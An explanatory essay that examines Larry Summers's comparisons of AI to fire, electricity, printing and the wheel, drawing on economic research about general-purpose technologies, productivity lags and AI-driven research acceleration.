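# Larry Summers's comparisons of AI to printing, electricity, the wheel and fire

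## What Summers has said, and what he means by a general-purpose technology

Larry Summers is an American economist who served as US Treasury secretary from 1999 to 2001 and as president of Harvard University from 2001 to 2006. He was a director of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, from November 2023 to November 2025. Since ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, he has compared artificial intelligence (AI) to the printing press, electricity, the wheel and fire, mostly in broadcasts, podcasts and talks.

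Summers's comparisons contain three claims that are easily confused. He ranks AI among the most important technologies in history. He warns that its economic gains may take time, as electricity's did. He also thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because it can help improve itself. The comparisons draw on the economic concept of a general-purpose technology, a term Summers has used himself.

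### What makes a technology general-purpose

The standard definition of a general-purpose technology comes from the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. Their 1992 paper, *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, began from the observation that a few key technologies appear to drive whole eras of growth. They attributed three characteristics to such technologies, and the steam engine, one of their examples, has all three.

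A general-purpose technology is pervasive, meaning that many industries use it as an input. Steam engines, for example, pumped water out of mines, then powered cotton mills, then pulled trains. Such a technology also has room to improve. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 burned so much coal that it was practical mainly at coal mines. James Watt sharply reduced fuel costs, and later engineers built high-pressure engines small enough to put on wheels. Jovanovic and Rousseau, restating these criteria, add that improvement should keep lowering costs.

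The last characteristic, "innovational complementarities", means that when the technology improves, research in the industries that use it becomes more productive. A lighter steam engine made it worth designing a locomotive, and the locomotive made it worth improving rails, bridges and signals. Much of the economic gain from steam therefore came from inventions by people who did not build engines.

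Summers described the same process in plain language on a medical podcast in December 2024. He said people first use a new technology to do an old task better, and the large effects come once they think of new tasks. His example was the film camera, which people first used to record plays from the back of theaters.

AI seems to meet these criteria. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, four economists on the staff of the US Federal Reserve, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), use a near-identical definition and find that AI appears to meet every part of it, though they note that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. But a technology can spread widely, keep improving and prompt further inventions, as the definition requires, without changing life as much as electricity did. Summers is therefore claiming more than that AI is a general-purpose technology.

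### The comparisons, 2022 to 2025

Summers made the first comparison on Bloomberg Television in December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's release. Harvard Kennedy School (2022), summarizing the video, wrote that he thought the advance "could be in line with" the invention of the wheel and the discovery of fire. The school was paraphrasing him, and its summary does not mention printing or electricity. Those comparisons come from The Hub, a Canadian news site, which reported that Summers put ChatGPT on a par with both and quoted him calling it "a profound thing for humanity". The Hub did not name the occasion, so it is unclear whether all four comparisons come from the same interview.

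A year later he sounded less sure. He had just joined OpenAI's board, and Bloomberg News' *Larry Summers Says OpenAI Technology 'Extraordinarily Important'* (2023) reports that he declined to discuss plans for the company because he had "been on the job two days". In a call with alumni that December, which Harvard Kennedy School published, he said it was still unresolved whether AI was the kind of development that comes along every ten, fifty, hundred or thousand years. He added that even a once-in-a-decade development would be very important.

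Summers's own examples fall at different points on that scale. Electricity is roughly a once-a-century technology, printing with movable type is rarer, and the wheel is rarer still. Fire is off the scale, since humans controlled it long before they farmed. Comparing AI to fire is therefore a much larger claim than comparing it to electricity, and Summers has made both comparisons.

Summers's later remarks tend to make the larger comparisons. At a forum in Hong Kong in March 2024, he said that over the next generation AI "could be the biggest thing" in economic history since the Industrial Revolution (Daniel (2024), *Larry Summers, now an OpenAI board member, thinks AI could replace*). In October he told the podcaster Joe Walker that AI "potentially has implications greater than any past technology" (full transcript in Walker (2024), *Larry Summers — AGI and the Next Industrial Revolution*).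 In December, on the medical journal NEJM AI's podcast, he said AI might prove to be the most important technology ever invented (NEJM AI Grand Rounds (2024), *The Economics of AI*). The same episode includes a more modest comparison for the near term, that AI may be to the internet as the computer was to the calculator.

Summers appears to have compared AI to fire again in January 2025, at a lunch for chief executives during the World Economic Forum in Davos. The evidence is thin, because the comparison appears in the headline of Caixin's *AI Is a Breakthrough on Par With the Discovery of Fire* (2025), and headlines often simplify. In a long conversation with the economist Markus Brunnermeier in September 2025, Summers compared the change his grandmother had lived through with the change his granddaughter might see. He also mentioned fire and electricity again, to point out that neither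 produces more of itself.

Summers made all but the earliest of these dated remarks while he was an OpenAI director, a role he told Walker took about a day a week. That interest is a reason for caution when he calls his company's field possibly the most important in history. But it cannot explain where the comparisons came from, because he compared AI to the wheel and fire almost a year before he joined the board. He made his most hesitant statement a few weeks after joining.

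Summers left OpenAI's board on 19 November 2025, after US lawmakers released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein (Metz, 2025, *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties*). He gave up his other public commitments the same week, including a paid role at Bloomberg Television, where he had first made the comparisons. He appears to have said little or nothing in public about AI since.

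### Which of his examples economists would accept

Summers uses the term loosely. On the NEJM AI podcast he spoke of "previous general purpose technologies" and gave electricity and fire as examples. Economists have tried to be stricter. In *Economic Transformations* (2005), Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar list 24 such technologies, from the domestication of plants to the internet and biotechnology. The list includes the wheel, printing and electricity, but not fire.

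Fire's absence from the list probably does little to weaken Summers's comparison, because the list covers about the last 10,000 years and people had been using fire for hundreds of thousands of years before that. Fire meets Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's criteria well. People used it for cooking, heating, clearing land and hardening clay, and they improved it from the open hearth to the kiln and the furnace. It also made other inventions possible, including the smelting of ore, which is among the 24 on the list.

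The list does not support a ranking of the technologies on it. It includes both the wheel and lean production, the method of manufacturing with minimal stock that Toyota developed. The steam engine, railways and steamships are separate entries. If AI belongs on the list, the definition does not establish whether it is comparable to the wheel or to lean production.

### What he infers from history

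Summers told Walker that technology, through its effect on productivity, is the largest part of what drives history. He based this on the long record of economic growth. People now alive make up only 7 percent of everyone who has ever lived, he said, yet two-thirds of all the GDP (the value of goods and services) in human history was produced in his own lifetime. He added that, on reasonable projections, the next fifty years could bring three times as much GDP as all of history so far.

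Summers's projection describes the world economy carrying on much as before, with or without AI. If world output grew by about 3.5 percent a year over his seventy years, and those years account for two-thirds of all output in history, as he says, then the total is roughly 40 times what the world now produces in a year. Three times that total is 120 years' worth of present output. Producing that much in fifty years would take growth of a little over 3 percent a year, which is slower than the growth of the past seventy.

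Summers gave Brunnermeier a version of this claim about his own granddaughter, who was then one year old. He said that probably two-thirds of all the GDP humans will have produced by the end of her life will be produced during it. This is even easier to reach, because on the same assumptions it takes 80 years of output at today's level. The world economy would get there by the time she was about 80 even if it never grew again.

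The better inference rests on the break that made these totals so lopsided. Output per person barely rose for most of history, then took off with the Industrial Revolution. Summers told Walker that growth on that scale was probably unimaginable to people beforehand, and he told Brunnermeier that it was "not implausible" that something of the kind lay ahead. This precedent is a reason not to rule out a second break, but it doesn't show how likely one is.

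Summers also compares his own life with that of his grandmother, who died in 1973 after, by his account, about seventy years. She saw the arrival of electrification, indoor plumbing, heating and cooling, cinema, radio and television. When she was young, a woman could expect to lose a child, a niece or a nephew; by the end of her life, such deaths were rare. The trip from New York to Tokyo had become quicker than the trip from New York to Miami had once been. Summers's own seventy years brought larger houses, more television channels, computers and mobile phones. He thinks ordinary life changed far less in his time than in hers, and that AI may make his granddaughter's life more like his grandmother's in this respect.

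The grandmother's story is compatible with the estimate that two-thirds of all output fell in the lifetime that saw the smaller change, because the story and the estimate cover different things. Total GDP rises when there are more people and when poorer countries catch up, and both happened on a huge scale after 1950. The story is about what was new in the daily life of one New Yorker. A second bathroom adds about as much to GDP as a first one does, but it changes a household much less.

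Bresnahan and Trajtenberg count the computer as a general-purpose technology, as do Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, yet it spread through the economy during the same decades that Summers finds disappointing. By his own account, then, a technology can meet the definition and still leave everyday life much as it was. His case needs AI to resemble electricity more than the computer, and calling AI a general-purpose technology is not enough to show that it does. Economists also disagree about whether computers fell short. Jovanovic and Rousseau cite Robert Gordon's view that information technology does not measure up to electricity, but they conclude that the two eras are similar.

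Brunnermeier pressed Summers on whether AI was the same kind of change as those of his grandmother's day. Summers did not insist that it was. He answered that the earlier changes all came from practical uses found for a large body of science, and that a technology that strengthens thought could have the same effect again. He also based his forecast on the life sciences and the prospect of much cheaper energy, not on AI alone.

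### What could happen and what he predicts

Most of Summers's famous comparisons are statements of possibility, such as that AI "could be" the biggest thing since the Industrial Revolution, or that it is "possible" that it will be the most important technology ever. Nobody can prove such claims wrong for a very long time, and newspapers tend to drop the qualifier.

He has made more specific predictions on a few occasions. On NEJM AI Grand Rounds he put an "even money chance" (50%) on historians of the "second-fifth of the 21st century", which ends around 2040, treating Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the war in Ukraine as secondary to the arrival of human-like intelligence in machines. He had earlier predicted in Hong Kong that AI would not bring a "productivity miracle" within three to five years, or before 2027 at the earliest. He also said there, as Daniel reported, that he expects AI to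 replace a doctor's difficult diagnosis before it replaces a nurse holding a frightened patient's hand.

Summers has been more restrained about growth than his comparisons suggest. When Walker asked about a world economy growing ten times as fast as today, Summers said that a substantial acceleration was possible but that he found a tenfold one, with productivity doubling every four years, "hard to imagine".

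By September 2025 he was more confident about the general direction than he had been when speaking to the alumni in 2023. He told Brunnermeier that "with quite high probability" the world had entered a new era of progress. He was vaguer about his granddaughter, speaking of a "good chance" and a "substantial prospect". He said that AI researchers, who talked to him of 10 percent annual productivity growth and 25 percent unemployment, would find his views too limited, while people with a more conventional outlook expected less than he did.

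## Why electricity's gains came late, and whether AI's will too

In the alumni call of December 2023, Summers made large claims for AI but warned that its effects might take time. He said electricity had "a very long lag" before it made the whole economy more productive. In general, he said, technologies "take longer to happen than you think they will" and then happen faster than you thought they could. He gave the example of Amazon's electronic reader, the Kindle, according to Harvard Kennedy School's transcript. People talked about reading on screens for years while little changed, and then many gave up paper newspapers.

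Summers gave no number of years, so the rule is hard to test. With electricity, nearly forty years passed between the first electric motors in American factories and the surge in productivity. Only some of the causes of that delay apply to AI, so AI's gains will probably also come late, but there is little reason to expect them to take as long.

### How factories electrified

The economic historian Paul David made the delay in electricity's gains famous in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer* (a dynamo is an electric generator). Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) had already described how American factories switched to electric power.

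Before electricity, a single steam engine or water wheel usually powered a whole factory. It turned metal shafts that ran the length of each ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery a year later. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms. The motor let the mill use power from a dam upriver, but the factory floor did not change.

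During the 1890s some factory owners divided their machines into groups, each with its own electric motor and a short shaft. They could now shut down one department while the others ran, and they typically burned 20 to 25 percent less coal. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so the saving came to less than 1 percent of the total. Owners who considered only the fuel savings had little reason to switch quickly.

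The larger gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor. Most engineers of the 1890s advised against this for all but the largest machines, because separate motors needed five to seven times the total capacity of one shared motor. But without overhead shafts, manufacturers could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes above them and put up lighter buildings. In 1901 Columbia professor Francis Crocker summarized manufacturers' reports that driving machines electrically often raised output by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machines and workers.

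Most factories still took another two decades to adopt individual motors. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, attribute the delay largely to old factories that still worked well enough to make replacing them unprofitable. Electricity from utilities also stayed expensive until about 1914 to 1917, when large regional power stations began to lower prices. In the 1920s firms invested heavily in new factories, which they could design for individual motors from the start.

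Devine's figures, with David and Wright's share for 1919, show how late the gains came:

| Year | Electric motors' share of power for factory machinery | Output per hour in US manufacturing (1899 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 128 |
| 1929 | about 78% | 220 |

Output per hour rose by 28 percent in the twenty years it took electric motors to reach half of the total, and by 72 percent in the next ten.

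Changes in the labor market also contributed. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the 1920s industrial wages, adjusted for prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright argue that the surge came from two largely separate developments, electrification and the new labor market, that happened at the same time. If they are right, the forty-year delay was partly an accident of timing and isn't a reliable guide to how long other great technologies will take to produce gains.

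### How much of the delay applies to AI

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (2019), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson trace such delays to two causes. An economy needs time to build enough of the new equipment, and firms need time to work out and pay for the changes that make the equipment useful.

Offices need less new equipment to adopt AI than they needed to adopt computers. Computers took more than 25 years from the invention of the integrated circuit to reach their long-run share of business equipment, about 5 percent. Data centers for AI are also expensive and slow to build, but office workers can use them through the computers and internet connections their firms already have.

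Companies that installed large planning systems in earlier decades almost always spent several times as much on redesigning work and training staff as on the hardware and software. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found that firms' productivity gains from computers kept growing for about seven years. Online shopping took even longer to develop, because sellers had to build warehouses and delivery networks and customers had to change their habits. It made up 0.2 percent of US retail sales in 1999, at the height of the excitement about it, and was only approaching 10 percent nearly two decades later.

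A law firm that uses AI to draft the same contracts for the same clients is roughly where the Taftville mill was in 1895. The Federal Reserve economists found that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, so much of the economy has not reached even that stage. AI could shorten the delay if it helps firms redesign their work, or if, as Summers expects, it speeds up its own improvement.

The comparison with electricity is also biased, because people choose it knowing that electricity succeeded. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors accept that hopes for a technology can be wrong, and point out that nuclear power never became "too cheap to meter". In its early years, a technology whose gains will come late looks much like one whose gains will never come, so weak productivity growth is no evidence that a boom is coming.

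But it is not good evidence against a boom either. The same authors compared growth in US labor productivity (output per hour worked) in each ten-year period since 1948 with growth in the ten years before it. Growth in the earlier period explained less than 1 percent of the variation in growth in the later one.

### The productivity J-curve

Official statistics can add to the apparent delay. When a firm adopts a major new technology, it spends money on training, software and redesigning work. Official statistics leave out much of this intangible investment, so measured productivity understates the gains at first and overstates them later, a pattern Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call the productivity J-curve.

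Summers helped to name the productivity J-curve. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson thank him in their 2019 chapter for suggesting the analogy, and in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018) they explain that he had in mind a pattern in international trade. When a country's currency loses value, its imports cost more at once, but buyers take time to change what they buy. The trade balance therefore gets worse before it gets better, forming a J on a graph.

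Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. It moves 10 of them to redesigning how the firm works, and output falls to 90 units. Those 10 are producing a better way of running the firm, but statisticians don't count that as output. They still count all 100 workers, so they record a 10 percent fall in productivity.

When the redesign ends, all 100 workers do their usual work again and produce 115 units. Statisticians record a 28 percent increase, from 90 to 115. The real improvement is 15 percent, from 100 to 115, and it took 10 people a year of work to achieve.

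Economists usually look for such gains in total factor productivity, the part of output growth not explained by more labor or more capital. The standard calculation is:

Official growth in total factor productivity = output growth − (capital's share × growth in capital) − (labor's share × growth in labor)

Each share is a proportion of measured output. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors correct the result for intangible investment:

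Corrected growth = official growth + (intangible investment's share × its growth) − (intangible capital's share × its growth)

The correction adds a term for the redesigns, training and software that firms are now producing, and subtracts one for the help they get from those they produced earlier. Official growth is too low while this intangible investment is growing quickly, because the added term is larger, and too high once the investment slows and the subtracted term becomes larger. The error in the growth rate disappears when both the investment and the stock built up from it stop growing.

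The published version of *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) applied this method to the United States. It estimated that total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent above the official level, because of uncounted investment connected with computer hardware and software. A revised abstract of the working paper gives a gap of 11.3 percent at the end of 2004.

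The gap widened from 11.3 to 15.9 percent in thirteen years, so official figures understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year. US labor productivity growth slowed by much more, from 2.8 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 1.3 percent in 2005–2016, so the J-curve probably explains only a small part of the slowdown.

These estimates are also uncertain, because the economists had to infer the hidden investment from share prices. When investors value a firm at more than its recorded assets, the method treats part of the difference as intangible capital, but a stock-market bubble could produce the same difference. The estimates are mainly about computers, and the abstract describes AI's effect on measured productivity at the time as "small but growing".

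Summers uses a looser version of the idea. He told his Hong Kong audience in March 2024 that productivity gains from a new idea take years of investment and research, which describes a real delay rather than an error in the statistics. Electricity's delay was also mostly real, since a factory that still ran on shafts and belts in 1910 was not producing extra goods that statisticians had missed.

### Self-driving cars and the 2024 forecast

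In Hong Kong, Summers forecast no "productivity miracle" within three to five years. His reason was the "last mile", the work of turning an impressive technology into something the public can use, which he thought usually took longer than people hoped. Daniel reported that Summers's example was self-driving cars, which tens or even hundreds of thousands of people had worked on for years without one chauffeur, truck driver or taxi driver yet losing a job. Summers had told the alumni a few months earlier that such cars "have been two years away for the last 10".

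Brynjolfsson and his co-authors had already quantified this example. Companies invested about $80 billion in self-driving vehicles from 2014 to 2017 and sold almost nothing to consumers. They calculated that if all the money had gone on labor, the investment would have lowered measured US labor productivity by about 0.1 percent a year.

To illustrate the later gain, they supposed that self-driving vehicles would cut the number of professional drivers in America from 3.5 million to 1.5 million. The private sector could then produce the same output with 120 million workers instead of 122 million, which would raise productivity by 1.7 percent. Spread over ten years, the direct effect would be modest, adding 0.17 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

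Self-driving cars have since become an ordinary service in some American cities. By late 2026, Waymo, Google's sister company, was providing more than half a million rides a week.

If a full-time taxi driver gives about 100 rides a week, Waymo's ridership is equivalent to the work of roughly 5,000 drivers. It has probably displaced fewer than that, because some of its passengers would otherwise have driven themselves or stayed at home. Summers may no longer be right that no driver has lost a job, but he is still right that self-driving cars have had almost no effect on national productivity, because 5,000 jobs are a tiny fraction of the 3.5 million in driving.

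The forecast cannot be judged yet, because the three to five years end between March 2027 and March 2029. That will be hard even then, because Summers did not say how much growth would count as a miracle.

### From Solow's paradox to Greenspan's bet

By September 2025 Summers was putting less weight on the delay. Brunnermeier had asked him about the Solow paradox, named after the economist Robert Solow, who wrote in 1987 that one could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Summers replied that it was too early to say the same of AI, because Solow was writing after a decade or more of heavy investment in computers and AI was only in "year two or three".

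That count begins with ChatGPT. In 2017, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson were already describing a new version of Solow's paradox, in which companies were investing heavily in machine learning while productivity growth was low. If the count begins in the early 2010s, when machine learning began advancing rapidly, AI has had about as long as Summers allows computers. His answer is more convincing if it applies only to chatbots and later systems, which few firms used before 2023.

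If anything, Summers leaned toward expecting AI's productivity gains to come soon. In the transcript he published with Brunnermeier, he compared the moment to 1995, when Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, concluded that productivity was about to grow faster. Summers judged the anecdotal evidence for AI to be substantially stronger than the evidence Greenspan had.

*Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that official figures showed US labor productivity growing by only 0.83 percent a year from 1988 to 1996. But firms were spending heavily on computers, and their profits were rising while inflation stayed low, so Greenspan inferred that workers were becoming more productive than the figures showed. If so, firms could raise wages without raising prices, and the Federal Reserve could let the economy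 grow quickly without raising interest rates to prevent inflation. In July 1996 he told Congress that the country was living through a "perhaps once-in-a-century" event.

Productivity growth did speed up, to 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, before falling to 1.3 percent. Ten years at the higher rate leave output per hour about 16 percent higher than ten years at the lower one. Such a gain is large, but it is closer to the effect of computers than to that of electricity in the 1920s, when manufacturing output per hour rose by 72 percent in a decade. Summers could therefore expect a Greenspan-style acceleration and still be right that there would be no miracle.

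Summers's comparison with Greenspan is weaker evidence than it sounds. People remember Greenspan's judgment because it proved correct, and Summers said that other periods had produced plenty of anecdotes too. Besides anecdotes, Greenspan had profit and inflation data that were hard to reconcile with the official productivity figures. Summers gave Brunnermeier no comparable evidence for AI.

With this comparison, Summers also departs from the electricity analogy. A productivity acceleration within a few years of ChatGPT would come far sooner than electricity's did. It would also come sooner than the one from computers, which took from Intel's first microprocessor in 1971 until about 1995. Confirming an acceleration could still take a long time. In January 2000, more than three years after Greenspan's testimony, David reported that even the more optimistic academic economists were waiting to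 see whether the improvement would last, which is a reason for patience with the productivity figures for 2025 and 2026.

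## Where Summers says the comparison fails: AI can improve itself

Summers thinks AI could matter more than any earlier technology because it can help make better AI. In October 2024 he told Walker that "fire doesn't make more fire, electricity doesn't make more electricity", whereas AI can improve itself. The claim about fire is literally false, because fire spreads. He put the point more carefully in September 2025, saying that fire doesn't make "more and better fire" and that lamps don't produce better ways of making light.

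The careful version of Summers's argument rests on AI's ability to do some of the programming and research that lead to the next generation of AI, a process known as self-improvement. In a transcript he published with Brunnermeier, Summers said this "recursive aspect" at least raised the probability of a profound break within the next decade. He said he was open to the idea that progress would speed up greatly in many fields, but not confident of it.

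### How self-improvement could speed up growth

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, worked out the economics of this feedback loop five years before ChatGPT. They treat research as a collection of tasks, some of which machines can do. If machines do all of them, the model becomes very simple:

New ideas per year = K × A^φ

K is the stock of machines, A is the stock of ideas, and φ measures how much existing ideas help in finding new ones. When φ is above zero, each discovery makes the next one easier. New ideas raise output, part of the extra output pays for more machines, and the machines find more ideas. No step in this loop depends on people, and in the model incomes become infinite in a finite time.

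A simplified example shows how that can happen. Suppose technology improves by 2 percent a year at first, and its growth rate rises in proportion to its level. The first doubling takes 25 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into the first 50 years. Real economies cannot become infinite, so growth would keep accelerating until it reached a limit the model leaves out, such as a shortage of land or energy.

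The outcome is very different if some research tasks still need people and doing more of the other tasks can't make up for them. For example, more data analysis may not make up for a poorly chosen experiment. Aghion and his co-authors treat this as the natural case. A single burst of automation then usually makes the economy richer without changing its long-run growth rate. Growth stays higher only if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, while researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer. Even then, growth is steady and does not explode.

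If machines' work can more easily make up for people's, partial automation may be enough. The condition for an explosion in that version of the model is:

σ/(1 − α) × β/(1 − φ) > 1

Machines do a share α of the tasks in ordinary production and a share β of those in research, and σ measures how strongly ideas raise output. With α at one-third and σ at 1, growth explodes once machines do more than two-thirds of research tasks, provided existing ideas neither help nor hinder new discoveries (φ = 0). If ideas get harder to find, with φ at −1, even fully automating research does not make growth explode. Whether growth will accelerate therefore depends on how much of the work AI takes over and how hard the remaining discoveries are, so Summers's observation that AI can improve itself does not settle the question.

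### A difference in kind or in degree

Earlier technologies also contributed to their own improvement. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal. For decades, engineers have designed computer chips using software that runs on earlier chips. Economists have long recognized a class of inventions that aid invention.

Charles Jones, one of the three economists behind the 2017 model, points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026) that many earlier general-purpose technologies also automated part of research, mainly through better scientific tools. Yet income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. He adds that ideas may be getting harder to find, in which case growth would have slowed without these technologies. AI might likewise only keep growth at 2 percent for a few more decades.

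Chip-design software lays out circuits, but people still decide which chip to build and whether the result is good enough. Current AI systems can do a wider range of such work. In the model, this remains a difference of degree until no essential task needs a person, when it becomes a difference in kind.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) simulate how quickly growth could accelerate when automation produces ideas and ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, annual growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If AI instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, incomes become infinite around 2060. Even in that case, this happens only once machines have taken over the last tasks that hold production back.

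These dates are rough. The paper is a preliminary draft, and Jones and Tonetti built its record of past automation by asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines took over and when, a step they call "heroic".

### How much AI research AI does

Walker asked Summers what share of AI researchers' time was spent on tasks that AI would do for them in five years. Summers said he would be quite surprised by an answer below 25 percent or above 75 percent. When Walker suggested about 50 percent, Summers declined to narrow the range. He expected AI to take over scheduling and other routine work first, but thought its ability to program would also help a great deal with the research itself.

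The five years end in October 2029. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. If that estimate is taken at face value, AI had passed the bottom of Summers's range three years before the period ends.

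But Anthropic measured something different from what Summers was asked about. Its figure of 26 percent could understate the share he was asked about, because Claude may do many tasks within projects that people lead. It could also overstate that share, because he was asked about the work researchers did in 2024. When AI makes one kind of experiment easier to run, a company runs more experiments of that kind, and AI's share of the total rises even if it has taken over few of the old tasks. Anthropic also relied on ratings from its own models.

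OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a success rate instead. When given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the company's AI agents completed an estimated 46 percent without help in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. These figures exclude tasks that researchers chose not to delegate, so 46 percent is not AI's share of OpenAI's research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the company as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

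Neither company's figure shows whether AI is speeding up the development of better AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses that question more directly. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen of its staff. Using an index of benchmark scores, it estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

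The estimate is sensitive to the choice of method and data. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative. Still, this is the best public evidence for the loop Summers described, and it is consistent with what he expected.

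Summers's lower limit of 25 percent now looks safe, though his upper limit is less certain. He made a bolder claim to Brunnermeier, saying that leading AI companies expected AI to replace a substantial part of their programming and research staff within months rather than years. Fourteen months later, OpenAI still described people as central.

AI that does a quarter or even half of the work does not necessarily speed up research in proportion. If a researcher spends half the week writing code and AI makes the coding instant, the researcher can finish at most twice as many projects. Thomas Kwa argues similarly about Anthropic's code output that when other work is a strict bottleneck, even the amount of code produced can rise only to a limit, however fast coding becomes.

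### Why a fast-improving sector can shrink

Summers gave Walker a reason of his own to doubt that growth will keep accelerating. Walker had asked about William Baumol's cost disease, the finding that activities whose productivity grows slowly take up a rising share of spending. Summers replied that when a sector's productivity grows very fast, its prices fall and it usually shrinks as a share of the economy.

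His first example was farming. Farmers became vastly more productive, but people wanted only so much food, so agriculture's share of the economy fell. His second example was lighting, whose history the economist William Nordhaus had studied. Summers said lighting improved by 8 to 10 percent a year for many decades. Children now play baseball under floodlights, which they rarely did when he was a boy. But although candlemaking was a significant industry in the nineteenth century, nobody now thinks of lighting as an important part of the economy.

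The result depends on the elasticity of demand, which is how strongly the quantity people buy responds to price. A price cut raises total spending on the product if the elasticity is above one and lowers it if the elasticity is below one.

Imagine an economy with two sectors that start out equal in size. Productivity grows by 20 percent a year in one and by 1 percent in the other, so overall growth begins at 10.5 percent. The table shows what happens if people always buy the two outputs in the same proportions, however cheap one becomes, and if they always divide their spending equally between them.

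| Year | Fast sector's share of spending, fixed proportions | Overall growth, fixed proportions | Overall growth, equal spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| 10 | 15% | 3.9% | 10.5% |
| 20 | 3% | 1.6% | 10.5% |

With fixed proportions, the fast sector's productivity rises about sixfold in ten years, and its output becomes so cheap that it contributes little to overall growth, which gradually falls toward the slow sector's rate of 1 percent. People still gain a great deal, since total output rises by about 87 percent in the first decade. But making the fast sector even faster would do little for long-run growth. Faster progress in the slow sector would help, so AI's effect on growth may depend more on what it does for nursing and construction than on how quickly it improves software.

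Summers told Walker it was "almost inevitable" that activities which take time and involve other people would become a larger share of the economy. Twenty minutes of intimacy between two people, he said, will always take twenty minutes. A year later he was less sure, telling Brunnermeier that anyone highly confident about whether elasticities would be above or below one in the very long run was probably making a mistake. That is sensible, but it weakens his earlier argument, because the sector with fast productivity growth shrinks as a share of the economy only if people respond weakly to lower prices.

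### Why he finds tenfold growth hard to imagine

The tenfold growth Walker asked about would be roughly 20 percent a year, enough to make productivity more than 200 times higher after thirty years. Summers objected that some things are hard to hurry, such as putting up a building or making a plan.

The cost disease makes such growth even harder to reach. If 30 percent of spending goes to activities that AI cannot speed up at all, productivity in the rest of the economy has to grow by about 29 percent a year for the average to reach 20 percent. As prices in the faster-growing part fall, its share of spending will tend to shrink, which will raise the required rate.

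In a different context, Summers complained to Brunnermeier that America had taken five years to repair a 300-foot bridge beside Harvard. In that time, an economy growing by 20 percent a year would reach about two and a half times its original size. Better AI might have produced the engineering drawings in an afternoon, but Summers blamed the delay on an inability to coordinate and get things done.

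Tenfold growth is still possible. Robots might build much faster than people, and governments might approve projects more quickly. Summers acknowledged that the growth after the Industrial Revolution was probably hard to imagine beforehand too.

### Between the AI insiders and the economists

Jones reaches a similar conclusion by looking at production. In an essay in the Summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, he compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. A smartphone maker needs a design, precisely made chips, parts that arrive on time and shops to sell the phones, and a failure at any stage spoils the rest. Desktop computers now have about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but economists have not become 100 million times more productive, because they still have to decide what to calculate.

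A simple version of his model gives the gain from making some tasks unlimited and free:

New output ÷ old output = 1/(1 − s)

Here s is the share of the economy that those tasks originally made up. Software makes up about 2 percent of American output, so unlimited free software would raise total output by only about 2 percent. The journal's managing editor, who writes the blog Conversable Economist (2026), describes another illustrative calculation in which AI takes over all cognitive labor and GDP rises by 19 percent. Jones does not rule out much larger effects. He thinks annual growth could exceed 5 percent over several decades if AI eventually removes nearly all the weak links.

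Jones has been a paid employee of Anthropic, on leave from Stanford University, since 30 June 2026. The company approached him when the essay was already in proof, so the job is unlikely to have influenced his argument, which is also far more cautious than the forecasts of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Forecasts differ widely, according to a summary from Princeton (2026). Amodei projects growth of 10 to 20 percent a year, while the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.5 percent in total over a decade. Some models support the insiders' forecasts. In a model from the research group Epoch AI, world output grows by 12 percent a year once AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, even with assumptions that make bottlenecks more severe.

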